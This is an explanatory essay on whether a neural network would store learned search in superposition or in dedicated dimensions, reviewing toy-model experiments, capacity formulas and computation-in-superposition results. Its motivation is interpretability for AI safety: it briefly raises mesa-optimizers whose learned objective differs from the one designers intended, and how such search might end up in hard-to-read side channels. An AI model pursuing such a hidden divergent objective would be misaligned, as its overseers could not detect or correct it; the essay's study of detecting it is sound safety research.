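# Would a neural network store learned search in superposition or in dedicated dimensions?

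## What it means for search to share dimensions or have its own

Neural networks turn an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does to the list it receives, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Nobody specifies what the layers should compute along the way. They might come to compute a search, a process that generates or compares candidate plans and favours those that score well on some objective. A search that arises this way is called learned search. AI safety researchers would like to be able to find it, because an objective that a network acquired in training may differ from the one its designers intended. How hard it would be to find depends partly on how the network stores it. Some of the things a network represents have a dimension to themselves and others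 share dimensions, and the theory of superposition is meant to explain which do which.

### Features and the dimensions that hold them

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a particular input. A layer of 500 units produces 500 activations, which can be treated as a point in a 500-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this point as a sum of features. A feature is a property the network represents, such as whether a passage is in French, and it usually corresponds to a direction in the space. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activations extend in that direction. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that encode words in a language model, provide a familiar example. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

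A 500-dimensional space has at most 500 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition uses these overlapping directions to store more features than there are dimensions. The overlap causes interference, which is the error that other active features add when one feature is read. Whether superposition is worthwhile despite this error depends on how often the features are active and how important they are. Features that are never active together don't interfere with each other. Features active on most inputs are called dense, and those active on few are called sparse. A feature's importance is the weight that errors on it carry in the training loss.

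Two features and one dimension are enough to show when sharing a dimension is better than dedicating it to one feature. Suppose each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. If the network stores one feature exactly and always reports the other as off, its expected squared error is p. It could instead store both in opposite directions, one as +1 and the other as −1, and read the positive part of the number as the first feature and the negative part as the second. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel to zero and both look absent. That happens with probability p² and makes both readings wrong, so the expected error is 2p². Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through this example and put the break-even point at p = 1/2. Sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002 when p is 0.01, but raises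 it from 0.9 to 1.62 when p is 0.9. If the network guessed the dropped feature's average instead of zero, sharing would reduce the error only when p is below 1/3.

Trained networks behave much as the arithmetic suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 features of declining importance into five dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the networks gave the five most important ones directions at right angles to each other and did not represent the other 15. As the features became sparser, the networks began to store extra ones in superposition, starting with the less important and only gradually affecting the most important.

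One formula measures how much of a dimension each feature has. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

where W_i is the vector along which the network stores feature i, the dot product measures the overlap between two vectors, and the sum runs over all the features, i included. For the opposite pair above, W_1 = 1 and W_2 = −1. Feature 1 therefore has a capacity of 1² / (1² + (−1)²) = 1/2, and by the same sum so does feature 2. Three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane overlap by −1/2 each, which gives each of them 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and this is what it means to have a dedicated dimension. A feature that the network ignores has 0.

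The capacities of the features in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, and how training divides this total among the features depends on their importance and sparsity. Shi and colleagues point out that capacity describes only geometry, so a feature with a capacity of 1 might have no influence on the output.

### Mixed neurons with nothing shared

Many individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This can be observed directly and is easily confused with superposition. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but so would other causes.

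If two features each have their own neuron and both feature directions are turned by 45 degrees, one feature lies along (0.71, 0.71) and the other along (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, so examining the neurons one by one would not separate them. Yet the two directions are still at right angles, both capacities are still 1, and turning the axes back recovers both features exactly. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. The natural method is to approximate the squares of x + y and x − y and take the difference, so every neuron depends on both x and y although the problem has only two dimensions. Shi and colleagues also review experiments in which random starting weights put several features on one neuron and training left them there, even though the network had plenty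 of room to separate them.

Neurons still matter because many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Axes that the architecture makes special in this way form a privileged basis. Word embeddings have no privileged basis, so a feature there is as likely to point in one direction as another. A search could therefore have several dimensions to itself without any neuron that people would label "search".

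### Search inside a trained network

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the usual starting point for definitions. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. The training algorithm is itself an optimizer, called the base optimizer. If training produces a network that also runs such a search, the network is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below") and the objective of its search is its mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and does not imply that the network contains a separate agent.

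On this definition, behaviour alone cannot show whether a network searches. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything; a person did the searching when designing it. Likewise, a network of well-tuned reflexes might play a game as well as one that plans, and only their internal structure would distinguish them.

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple model of when training would favour search. Suppose a task comes in N varieties, each needing a different policy, and training can apply a total amount of optimization P. It can use f(x) of this to build a network that does an amount x of search itself, and divide the rest among ready-made responses to the N varieties. Each variety then benefits from (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, the first term shrinks but x stays the same, because the network can direct its whole search at whichever variety it faces. They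 acknowledge that the assumptions are crude, but the model suggests that training favours search in tasks where almost every input is new.

They also concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, doubt that "search" has one either. An image classifier narrows a huge range of possible images down to one label, but few people would call that search. Human planners often look for constraints, such as the threats in a chess position that any good move must answer, instead of listing solutions. An investigator who looked only for a list of complete plans would miss this kind of search. It therefore seems safer to count any process that compares or narrows down plans against an objective as learned search, and to keep "mesa-optimizer" for networks that represent the objective internally.

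The remaining term, transparency constraint, means a penalty or an architecture imposed in training that is meant to make a network's parts readable. This differs from tools that analyse a network after training. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether the readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts training for sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention as transparency constraints. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the circuits (the parts of a network that suffice for a given task) were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary networks with a comparable loss, though the tasks were simple.

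Some of these designs leave unreadable routes open. They force a prediction to pass through a set of named concepts, then add a side channel for whatever the concepts leave out, to recover lost performance. Gao and colleagues still class these as transparent designs, though with some loss of fidelity. A search that the named concepts could not express might well end up in the side channel.

### Two inferences that point opposite ways

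Put together, these ideas suggest that search should be easy to find. The argument has four steps:

1. A network that relies on search runs it on most inputs, so the features involved are dense.
2. Search does much of the work of producing a good output, so errors in those features are costly and the features are important.
3. Dense, important features tend to get dimensions of their own.
4. Nothing interferes with a feature that has its own dimension, so a transparency constraint will expose it.

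The model from Hubinger and colleagues lends some support to the claim that search runs on most inputs, at least for a network trained on one demanding family of tasks. The claim is much less convincing for a general language model, which might search when the text is a chess game but have no use for search when it is a recipe. That a dedicated dimension would leave search exposed is a separate claim, since a penalty on activity may treat an always-active feature quite differently from a rare one.

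The opposite inference, that search would be stored in superposition, is based on what the search handles rather than how often it runs. In the middle of a chess problem, the network's activations would have to represent something like "this knight to that square, then that reply". A chessboard has 4,032 ordered pairs of squares, and therefore about 16 million sequences of two such moves, most of them impossible in any given position. A feature for any one sequence would be active on a tiny fraction of inputs. Networks store features that specific and rare in superposition, so on this view the search would be as hard to pick out as any obscure fact the network has stored. NicholasKees and janus argue that compression would also make the search hard to find, because the more a network compresses its candidates, the more they should resemble noise to an outside observer.

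The strength of this argument depends on which features the network uses to represent plans. If it had a separate feature for every sequence of moves, it would need millions. If it built plans from reusable features, such as one per square, it would need only a few dozen, and each would be active often.

Both inferences stretch superposition theory, which is about features, whereas a search is a process. In the theory's toy networks, the features are independent, made-up quantities that the network only has to reproduce. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over from these networks to real ones, and applying the results to planning is a further step.

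### Procedure, state and objective

The two inferences conflict less once search is divided into three parts. The search procedure is the set of weights that carries out the search, the search state is the candidate plans held in activations while it runs, and the objective is the representation of what is sought. This is a working division for sorting the evidence and is not taken from the literature, though others have made similar distinctions. NicholasKees and janus separate the search algorithm from its target. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, presents the network as a mesa-optimizer and locates its planning process and its learned measure of value separately.

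The search procedure consists of weights, so it has no direction in activation space and, strictly speaking, no capacity. It makes more sense to ask whether the neurons that run it are also used for other computations. Theory treats this question separately because computing with features takes more room than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a result that, for certain families of yes-or-no features, the number of dimensions needed to store them grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while m neurons can compute at most about m²/log m of them. Ignoring constants, a million such features might fit into a few dozen dimensions but take a few thousand neurons to compute.

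The case for superposition looks strongest for the search state, but a network that compares plans side by side has several of them active at once, which is when overlapping directions interfere. Three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane can be read perfectly one at a time, but if all three are equally active they sum to zero, which looks the same as none being active. This storage would work poorly for a network comparing three plans. The network could instead give competing plans directions that barely overlap with each other but do overlap with those of unrelated features, or it could consider the plans one after another. Some of the state might also be dense. The score of the best plan so far is a single number needed whenever the search runs, so it is a better candidate for its own dimension than any particular plan.

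The goal of the search could share dimensions or have its own, or it might not appear in the activations at all. If a network always has the same goal, training can build it into the weights. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues do something similar when they use a fixed offset to fill in the average value of a feature they have not stored. A goal has to be in the activations only if it changes, as it would in the general-purpose search that NicholasKees and janus describe, which takes its target as an input. If there were a handful of possible goals, each would be used often and could plausibly have its own dimension. With thousands of goals, each would be rare, and training would push them to share dimensions, as it would the plans.

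## Toy networks with one always-active feature among rare ones

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives an informal version of the rule that dense features, important features and features that need low error tend to get cleaner directions, which would make a search easy to find. Much of the evidence for this rule comes from toy networks in which every feature is active equally often. A search in a network full of rare features would instead be one of the few things running all the time. This mixed case is small enough to calculate by hand, and a few researchers have trained toy networks on versions of it. The rule holds fairly well for a feature whose value varies from input to input and whose errors matter a lot. It fails for a feature that is always on at the same value, and it weakens when features tend to be active together.

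### Ignored, shared or dedicated

Elhage and colleagues ran most of their storage experiments on this network:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x is a list of n feature values. The matrix W compresses it into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and column i of W is the direction along which the network stores feature i. The transpose Wᵀ reads each feature back along its own direction. The network then adds an adjustable offset, the bias, to each reading, and the ReLU function sets negative results to zero. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors on all features, each weighted by that feature's importance. In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

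The ReLU makes sharing dimensions worthwhile. Without it, the network can do no better than keep the m most important features and drop the rest, however sparse they are. The ReLU removes interference that pushes a reading below zero, and zero is the correct reading for an absent feature. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, though it shrinks genuine readings too.

A feature in this network can be ignored, share a dimension with another feature, or have a dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues studied when each happens by training networks to store two features in one dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1, varied the importance of the other from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features were active. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. The features shared the dimension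 only when they were sparse, and how sparse they had to be depended on their relative importance. The boundaries between the outcomes were sharp. The researchers explained this by calculating the loss of three fixed arrangements: storing only one feature (W = [1, 0]), storing only the other (W = [0, 1]), and storing the two as opposites (W = [1, −1]). As importance and sparsity vary, the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly from one to another.

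They repeated the exercise with three features in two dimensions. One candidate arrangement stores two features as opposites in one dimension and gives the third its own dimension. A network would need this arrangement for a learned search to have its own dimension, and it shows that a single layer can use both kinds of storage. Neurons can also be divided this way. When the researchers added a ReLU to the compressed layer, which makes its neurons a privileged basis, some networks had both neurons devoted to one feature and neurons that held several.

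In a comment published with the paper of Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, but without a bias. He found another arrangement, roughly W = [0.71, 0.71], in which both features point the same way and the network can recover only their sum. It appears when both features are dense and important. If two equally important features are always active, this arrangement has an expected error of 1/12. Storing only one of them has an error of 1/3 if the network outputs zero for the other, but also 1/12 if a bias supplies the other's average value. A network with a bias therefore has no reason to prefer one feature's own direction to a blend of the two. Elhage and colleagues note that larger networks in which every feature is fully dense also store arbitrary directions, because nothing singles out the individual features. Several always-active variables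 belonging to a search could therefore be mixed together even if the network has enough dimensions to store them separately.

Scherlis and colleagues also retrained the network with six equally sparse features in three dimensions. A feature orders of magnitude more important than any other still sometimes shared a dimension, although this did not happen when there was only one more feature than dimensions. So importance doesn't guarantee a rare feature a dedicated dimension.

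### A denser point in the pentagon

The features in the networks above were all equally sparse. Elhage and colleagues also varied the sparsity of one feature while keeping the others fixed. They started with five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs. The best network arranges these as a regular pentagon, which gives each feature a capacity of 2/5. When they made one feature denser, the other four moved away from it and it gained capacity. When they made it sparser, the others moved closer to it. Once it was sparse enough, the network stopped storing it and arranged the other four as two pairs of opposites.

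This is direct evidence that features get more space when they are active more often. It is less clear that they get a whole dimension, since the researchers describe a sudden change of arrangement only as a feature becomes sparser. Training in two dimensions was also difficult, so they had to fit each network several times and keep the best result.

### One always-active feature and one rare one

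The following calculation, which does not come from the literature, gives the extent of this effect in the two-feature network. Suppose features a and b are active independently with probabilities p_a and p_b, and that each takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1 when active.

If the network stores them as opposites with no bias, it holds the single number x_a − x_b. When only one feature is active, both readings are exact. When both are active, the network reads the larger as the difference between them and the smaller as zero, so each reading is wrong by exactly the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6, and both features are active with probability p_a·p_b, so

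cost of sharing = p_a · p_b · (I_a + I_b) / 6

where I_a and I_b are the importances. Alternatively, the network can give the whole dimension to a and always report b as zero. It then makes an error only when b is active, and the average square of a uniform number is 1/3, so

cost of dropping b = I_b · p_b / 3

Sharing is cheaper than dropping b when

I_a / I_b < 2/p_a − 1

If feature a is active on 1% of inputs, sharing is better unless a is more than 199 times as important as feature b. If a is active on half of inputs, the limit falls to 3, and if a is always active, it falls to 1.

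Making b rarer doesn't make sharing a dimension better than dropping b, because b's probability scales both losses equally. Suppose a is always active and three times as important as b. With b active on 1% of inputs, sharing gives a loss of 0.0067 and dropping b gives 0.0033. With b active on 0.01% of inputs, both losses are a hundred times smaller, so dropping b still gives half the loss. Sharing normally works because two rare features are seldom active together, but a is active whenever b is.

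The calculation above is simplified. If the network outputs the average of b instead of zero, the limit becomes (2 − 1.5p_b)/p_a − 1, which is never higher than the original limit. Training can also adjust the length of b's direction, which raises the limit from 1 to about 1.15 for an always-active a and a very rare b, with b stored at a weight of about −1.25. If b is active on 1% of inputs and a is less than about a fiftieth as important as b, the best choice is to give the dimension to b alone and let the bias supply the average of a.

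An always-active feature, a, that is slightly less important than b would thus share a dimension with it if only one were available. The result changes with two dimensions and a third feature, c. If b and c are each active on 1% of inputs and all three features are equally important, storing b and c as opposites adds about 0.00003 to the loss, whereas pairing a with b adds about 0.0033, a hundred times as much. The best arrangement therefore has b and c share one dimension and gives a its own. This version is more realistic because a real network has many rare features that could share in this way. It favours the inference that a varying, always-on part of a search would have its own dimension.

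### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues explain such results with an argument that does not depend on any particular arrangement of features. A layer has only as much capacity as it has dimensions, so training has to divide a fixed amount among the features. If a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for one feature than for another, moving capacity to the first improves the network. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions must therefore have the same marginal value, meaning the reduction in loss from a little more capacity. A feature whose marginal value is still higher than this at full capacity gets its own dimension, and a feature whose marginal value is lower even at zero capacity gets none.

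Sharing therefore depends on diminishing returns. If each extra bit of capacity makes the next bit more valuable, splitting the budget is wasteful and every feature gets all or nothing. To find out which case applies, the researchers studied a network that has to calculate

y = Σ v_i·x_i²

with fewer neurons than features. Here v_i is the importance of feature i. This task involves computing with shared neurons as well as storing features, but it can be solved exactly. All the features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

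The answer depends on kurtosis, written k, which for these features is the average of x⁴. It is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. A feature that is uniform when active has a kurtosis of 9/(5p), where p is the probability that it is active. That gives 9 for a feature active on 20% of inputs and 1.8 for one that is always active. A normally distributed feature that is never off has a kurtosis of 3. When k is above 3, returns diminish and a feature can share, with capacity

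C_i = (k−1)/(k−3) · v_i/λ − 2/(k−3)

where λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. A result above 1 means a full dimension and a result below 0 means none. When k is 3 or less, sharing never improves on the best all-or-nothing allocation.

Scherlis and colleagues also consider N features, of which one has importance V and the others have importance 1, with D neurons. The odd feature gets a full dimension when

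V ≥ (k−1)(N−1) / ((k−3)(D−1) + 2(N−1))

and gets nothing when

V ≤ 2(N−1) / ((k−3)D + 2(N−1))

With six features, three neurons and a kurtosis of 9, these limits are 40/22 (about 1.82) and 10/28 (about 0.36). Between them, the always-active feature shares dimensions with the rare ones.

The formulas assume that all features have the same kurtosis, but an always-active search feature would have a lower kurtosis than the rare features. Because the features are independent, each one's kurtosis appears only in its own term of the loss, so the formulas can be adjusted for the search feature alone. This extension is not in the paper, and nobody has checked it by training networks.

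Suppose the odd feature has a kurtosis of 3 and the other five keep a kurtosis of 9. The marginal value of capacity for the odd feature is then 2V², however much it has. For each of the others it is 2λ², where λ = 4/(3C+1) and C is that feature's capacity. If the odd feature gets no capacity, the others get 3/5 of a dimension each and λ is 1.43. If it gets a full dimension, the others get 2/5 each and λ is 1.82. The odd feature therefore shares dimensions with the others only when V is between 1.43 and 1.82.

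For a uniformly distributed feature that is always active, with a kurtosis of 1.8, the returns to giving it more of a dimension increase, so the best choice is either to ignore it or to give it a full dimension. Ignoring it adds 0.8V² to the loss. Giving it a full dimension cuts the other features from 3/5 to 2/5 of a dimension each, which raises their combined loss by about 5.19. The full dimension gives the lower loss only when V is above about 2.55.

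| Kurtosis of the odd feature | Example | Ignored | Shares | Own dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | uniform, active on 20% of inputs | V below 0.36 | 0.36 to 1.82 | above 1.82 |
| 3 | normally distributed, always active | V below 1.43 | 1.43 to 1.82 | above 1.82 |
| 1.8 | uniform, always active | V below 2.55 | never | above 2.55 |

As the odd feature becomes denser, the range in which it shares dimensions narrows and then vanishes, which agrees with the two-feature calculation. But the dense feature also needs to be more important before the network stores it, which looks like the opposite of what happened in the pentagon. The difference comes from how the two models scale their features. In the network of Elhage and colleagues, rare and common features are equally large when active, so ignoring a common one causes more error. Scherlis and colleagues give every feature the same variance,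 which makes rare features large when active. In their model, the loss from ignoring a feature is (k−1)v², which falls as the feature becomes denser. At a kurtosis of 1 the loss is zero, because x² is then the same on every input and the bias can supply it.

### When an always-on feature gets no dimension

In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) trained the network of Elhage and colleagues on features that differed in sparsity. He used five features in two dimensions, with eight random starting points for each of four cases. He also trained a larger version, with 80 features in 20 dimensions, and measured the total size of its weights. The direction of a stored feature has a length of about 1, so squaring this measure gives a rough count of the stored features. The count is about 57 for the larger network with uniform sparsity.

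| Case | Result with five features | Rough count out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Most important features are the densest | Important features get their own dimensions, and less important ones share or go unstored | 25 |
| Most important features are the sparsest | Every stored feature shares | 44 |
| Sparsity is random | Some features have their own dimension and some share | 33 |
| Importance is equal, sparsity varies | The densest features go unstored, and nearly all the others share | 41 |

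The networks did not store all five features in any of the four cases. The first case is the closest to the inference about search and supports it, since features that were both dense and important got their own dimensions. In the second, importance without density was not enough. Jain concludes from the last case that importance matters more than density for getting a dedicated dimension, because the densest features gained nothing from density alone.

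The last result surprised Jain, and readers of his post suggested two explanations. One was that dense features are the least efficient to store, because they take up room that several sparser features could share. The other, from Jake Ward, was that a feature present on nearly every input ends up in the bias. Jain accepted that this might be part of the answer but noted that it had not happened in his other cases, where importance varied.

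The mechanism that Ward described is simple. If a feature always has the value 0.7, the network can give it no direction at all and set its bias to 0.7. Its reading is then always correct, and its capacity is zero. If the feature is always on but varies, the bias can supply its average, and ignoring it costs its importance multiplied by its variance. For a feature that is uniform between 0 and 1 when active, this cost per unit of importance is

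p/3 − p²/4

The loss from ignoring a feature rises with p, the probability that the feature is active, until p reaches two thirds, then falls. Ignoring an always-active feature adds 1/12 to the loss, the same as ignoring one that is active on a third of inputs.

The two explanations work together. Among equally important features, giving a dimension to one that is always active reduces the loss by 1/12. Using the dimension to store two features as opposites, each active with probability p, reduces the loss by 2p/3 − 5p²/6, which is more than 1/12 when p is between about 0.16 and 0.64. This would account for Jain's result if his sparser features fell in that range. It would also explain why the densest features kept their dimensions when they were the most important.

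In a network that always searches, the bias could represent whatever stays constant, such as a fixed goal or a signal that search is running, so these would need no dimensions of their own. The bias can't replace the score of the best plan, which changes from input to input.

### Features that are active together

The calculations so far assume that features are independent, but the parts of a search would all be active whenever it ran. Elhage and colleagues tested this kind of dependence by linking features so that they were either all zero or all non-zero. The networks tended to give linked features directions at right angles to each other. When that was impossible, they placed the features close together, and when there was too little room for that, they merged them.

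A network can merge two features by storing a combination of them. If a and b are always on together, it can store (a + b)/√2 and ignore (a − b)/√2. Suppose their values, when on, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Storing the sum then preserves seven eighths of the total average squared value, while storing only a would preserve half. In an experiment with three linked pairs, Elhage and colleagues found that very sparse features formed a hexagon with linked features side by side. As they made the features denser, each pair collapsed into a single direction. Two quantities that a search always uses together could be merged in the same way if the network were short of dimensions, and anyone who found the resulting direction would see a blend of the two.

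In a larger network with two sets of linked features, the features within each set were almost at right angles to each other, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. The parts of a search might likewise be almost at right angles to each other while overlapping with features that are active at other times.

Whether other features can share the search's directions depends on whether the search switches off when it isn't needed. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tests this with 20 features in 10 dimensions. The loss counted half of the features on some inputs and the other half on the rest, but all of them could be active on any input. The networks stored about 16 to 18 features, with as much overlap as in networks with fixed importance. When the unneeded features were zero, the networks stored all 20, with no interference between features in the same half.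 Features that the loss ignored still interfered with the others if they were active. By the same reasoning, a language model that kept running a search while writing a recipe could not easily reuse the search's directions, even if the recipe didn't use the result.

Capacity can mislead when features share dimensions only within a group. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails are opposites along the remaining axis. None of the five has a capacity of 1, but the first three never interfere with the other two. The paper proves that when features in the toy network use all the available capacity, each one belongs entirely to a single such group, and different groups don't interact. A search could therefore have a group of dimensions to itself even though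 every feature inside it counted as shared. This would be superposition by the definition of a dedicated dimension, but the search would be much easier to isolate than one that shared dimensions with unrelated features.

Correlations between features can also lead common ones to share dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a network that compresses words into 800 dimensions and reconstructs them. The 522 most frequent words shared dimensions in linear superposition, where their directions overlapped but a plain linear readout could still recover them. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear filter such as the ReLU. Linear superposition can work for some features because words that tend to occur together can help reconstruct one another, which makes overlap less harmful.

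### Dense and rare features in larger networks

Recent experiments have used thousands of features rather than five or six. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network with 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active per input. Narrow networks stored some features well and left others out, even when all the features were identical. Networks above a critical width stored everything. The critical width grows in proportion to E·log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active at once. When the researchers made some features more frequent than others, the networks stored the frequent ones first and gave them more space.

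This result appears to contradict Jain's last case because the two experiments cover different ranges of feature frequency. The average feature in the network of Guo and colleagues is active on 0.5% of inputs, and for rare features, the loss from ignoring a feature rises with its frequency. The bias gives an advantage only as a feature becomes almost always active. Their formula for the loss from ignoring a feature has the same form as the one above, and for an always-active feature, only the variance remains.

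Their critical width also gives a rough idea of whether an always-active feature would get its own dimension in a large network. If every feature is active on 1% of inputs, one dimension is enough for about 22 of them, up to a constant factor. In the network of Elhage and colleagues, storing 22 such features would reduce the loss by at most about 0.07, while storing one always-active feature of the same importance would reduce it by 0.083. These figures are too close, and the constant too uncertain, to tell which use of the dimension would reduce the loss more. An always-active feature would need to be clearly more important than the average rare one to reliably get its own dimension. A search that determines the output would probably meet that requirement, but a minor variable inside the search may not.

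Training also affects how much a network's features share dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks weights, to control how much superposition a toy network has. With no superposition, the network gives the most frequent features directions at right angles to each other and ignores the rest. One network could therefore store search in dedicated dimensions while another, trained on the same data with different weight decay, stores it in superposition.

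Frequent activity is less likely to keep a feature from sharing dimensions when every other feature is active just as often. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the original experiments and finds that features never share dimensions when the network has as many dimensions as features. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74% of features shared dimensions even when each was active on 70% of inputs. When 160 features, each active on 1% of inputs, were stored in 20 dimensions, every feature overlapped slightly with many others. Each had a capacity of only about 0.08, which is below a standard cut-off for counting a feature as stored, although the network still represented it. Isolating a search stored this way would mean separating it from many features rather than a few.

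Trained language models contain dense directions, which are active on a large share of inputs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studies them with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It was unclear whether the dense dictionary entries reflected the model or the autoencoder. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that these entries covered and trained a new autoencoder, almost no dense entries appeared, which suggests that they reflect something in the model. The dense entries also tended to come in opposite pairs that together covered a single direction. Unlike the opposite features in the toy networks, such a pair may be one varying quantity that the autoencoder has split into its positive and negative halves. The researchers identified directions that track position in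 the text, parts of speech and changes in the content, and some linked to how certain the model's predictions are. None of these is a plan or a goal, but they show that a language model can devote directions to quantities it uses on most inputs.

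## Running a procedure on every input inside shared neurons

The toy networks above only had to store features and read them back, but a search also has to combine them. For example, a chess move is worth considering only if the piece can reach the square and the square is safe. Neurons compute these combinations, and the same neurons might serve dozens of other computations. Mathematical constructions show that computations can share neurons as long as few of them are active at once. The constructions do not rule out sharing for a computation that is always active, but their error formulas imply large errors in that case, and a network would usually do better to give such a computation its own neurons. How much trained networks share neurons in this way is still disputed.

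### Many ANDs from few neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies one of the simplest ways to combine two yes-or-no features, the logical AND, which is on only when both features are on. One neuron can compute an AND by adding the two features, each 0 or 1, subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU. But m features form about m²/2 pairs, and computing every AND this way, with one neuron per pair, would take far more neurons than a network has.

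In this construction, each neuron helps detect many pairs of features. It receives a random subset of the features, adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, so it responds when at least two of its features are on. A neuron that receives features 3, 8 and 21 therefore outputs 1 when 3 and 8 are on, but also when 3 and 21 are on. Averaging all the neurons that receive both 3 and 8 shows whether both are on. If 3 and 21 are on and 8 is off, the neuron above still outputs 1, but few of the other neurons in the average receive feature 21, so the average stays close to zero.

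This works only when few features are on at once. If at most s of the m features are on and there are n neurons, the error is at most s²·log²m/√n, up to a constant factor. For fixed s and error, about √m neurons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the features arrive in superposition. If each feature arrives on a separate input, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m. These results describe how the number of neurons grows and are a poor guide to actual sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that the factor of log⁸m in the separate-input result is about 25 billion for a million features.

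A search that looks several steps ahead would need many such layers in a row, and the errors would build up. To limit this, Hänni and colleagues alternate the computing layers with correction layers. A correction layer reads each feature, writes it to a random set of neurons and rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number. Rounding removes the noise if the noise has moved each neuron by at most a third, but the layer makes errors where three or more active features write to the same neuron. With this correction, a network about m^(2/3)·s² neurons wide can run a many-step logical circuit with m features per layer on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, using two layers per step. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

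The limit s applies only to how many features are on at once, so a single feature that is always on does not break the assumption. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may have many dense features, which their results would not cover.

The paper does not discuss this case, but suppose feature 21 is always on. Its constant 1 cancels the −1 in every neuron that receives it, so the neuron for 3, 8 and 21 now responds whenever 3 or 8 is on. The network can avoid this by leaving feature 21 out of these neurons, and it loses nothing because "3 and 21" now means the same as "3". A constant signal is therefore harmless, as it was for storage, where the bias could supply it. A running search is different because it has some features on for every input, but not always the same ones. These features would use up part of s every time. At a fixed width, the formula m^(2/3)·s² makes m proportional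 to 1/s³, so a search that raised s from 10 to 12 would cut the number of features the network could handle by about 42%.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable with small error. So being able to read "this move and that reply" from a network's activations is weak evidence that the network computes with it.

### The fewest neurons that will do

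Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a lower bound on the number of neurons needed. They considered a network that can compute any ordered list of m' ANDs, with its weights determining which list. If the weights take B bits to write down, the network can compute at most 2^B different functions. There are at least m'! possible lists, the number of ways to order m' items, so B must be at least on the order of m'·log m'. A layer connecting n neurons to n neurons has n² weights. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network therefore needs at least on the order of √(m'·log m') neurons. Storage takes only about log m' dimensions, which gives the gap between computing and storing that Shi and colleagues cite.

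Adler and Shavit prove that the limit still holds when the network makes errors on some inputs. They also construct a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m'·log m' neurons. It makes no errors when at most two features are on, and copies of it can run one after another to any depth.

This limit applies to a network that must be able to compute any list of ANDs. The all-pairs construction of Hänni and colleagues computes about m²/2 ANDs with only √m neurons. Shi and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the limit because the all-pairs network computes one fixed and very regular set. A search is also one particular procedure. If it applied the same test to every candidate plan, it might need far fewer neurons than the limit suggests, although nobody has calculated this for a search.

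Adler and Shavit's construction also needs a larger network when more features can be active. Allowing up to v active features increases the size by a factor of about v·2^v·log m, so going from five to six multiplies it by 2.4. Nobody has shown that every construction must grow this fast, but some limit on activity does seem necessary. Adler and Shavit note that if a single layer could compute ANDs with even modest sharing of neurons and no limit on active features, it would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a well-known conjecture in complexity theory.

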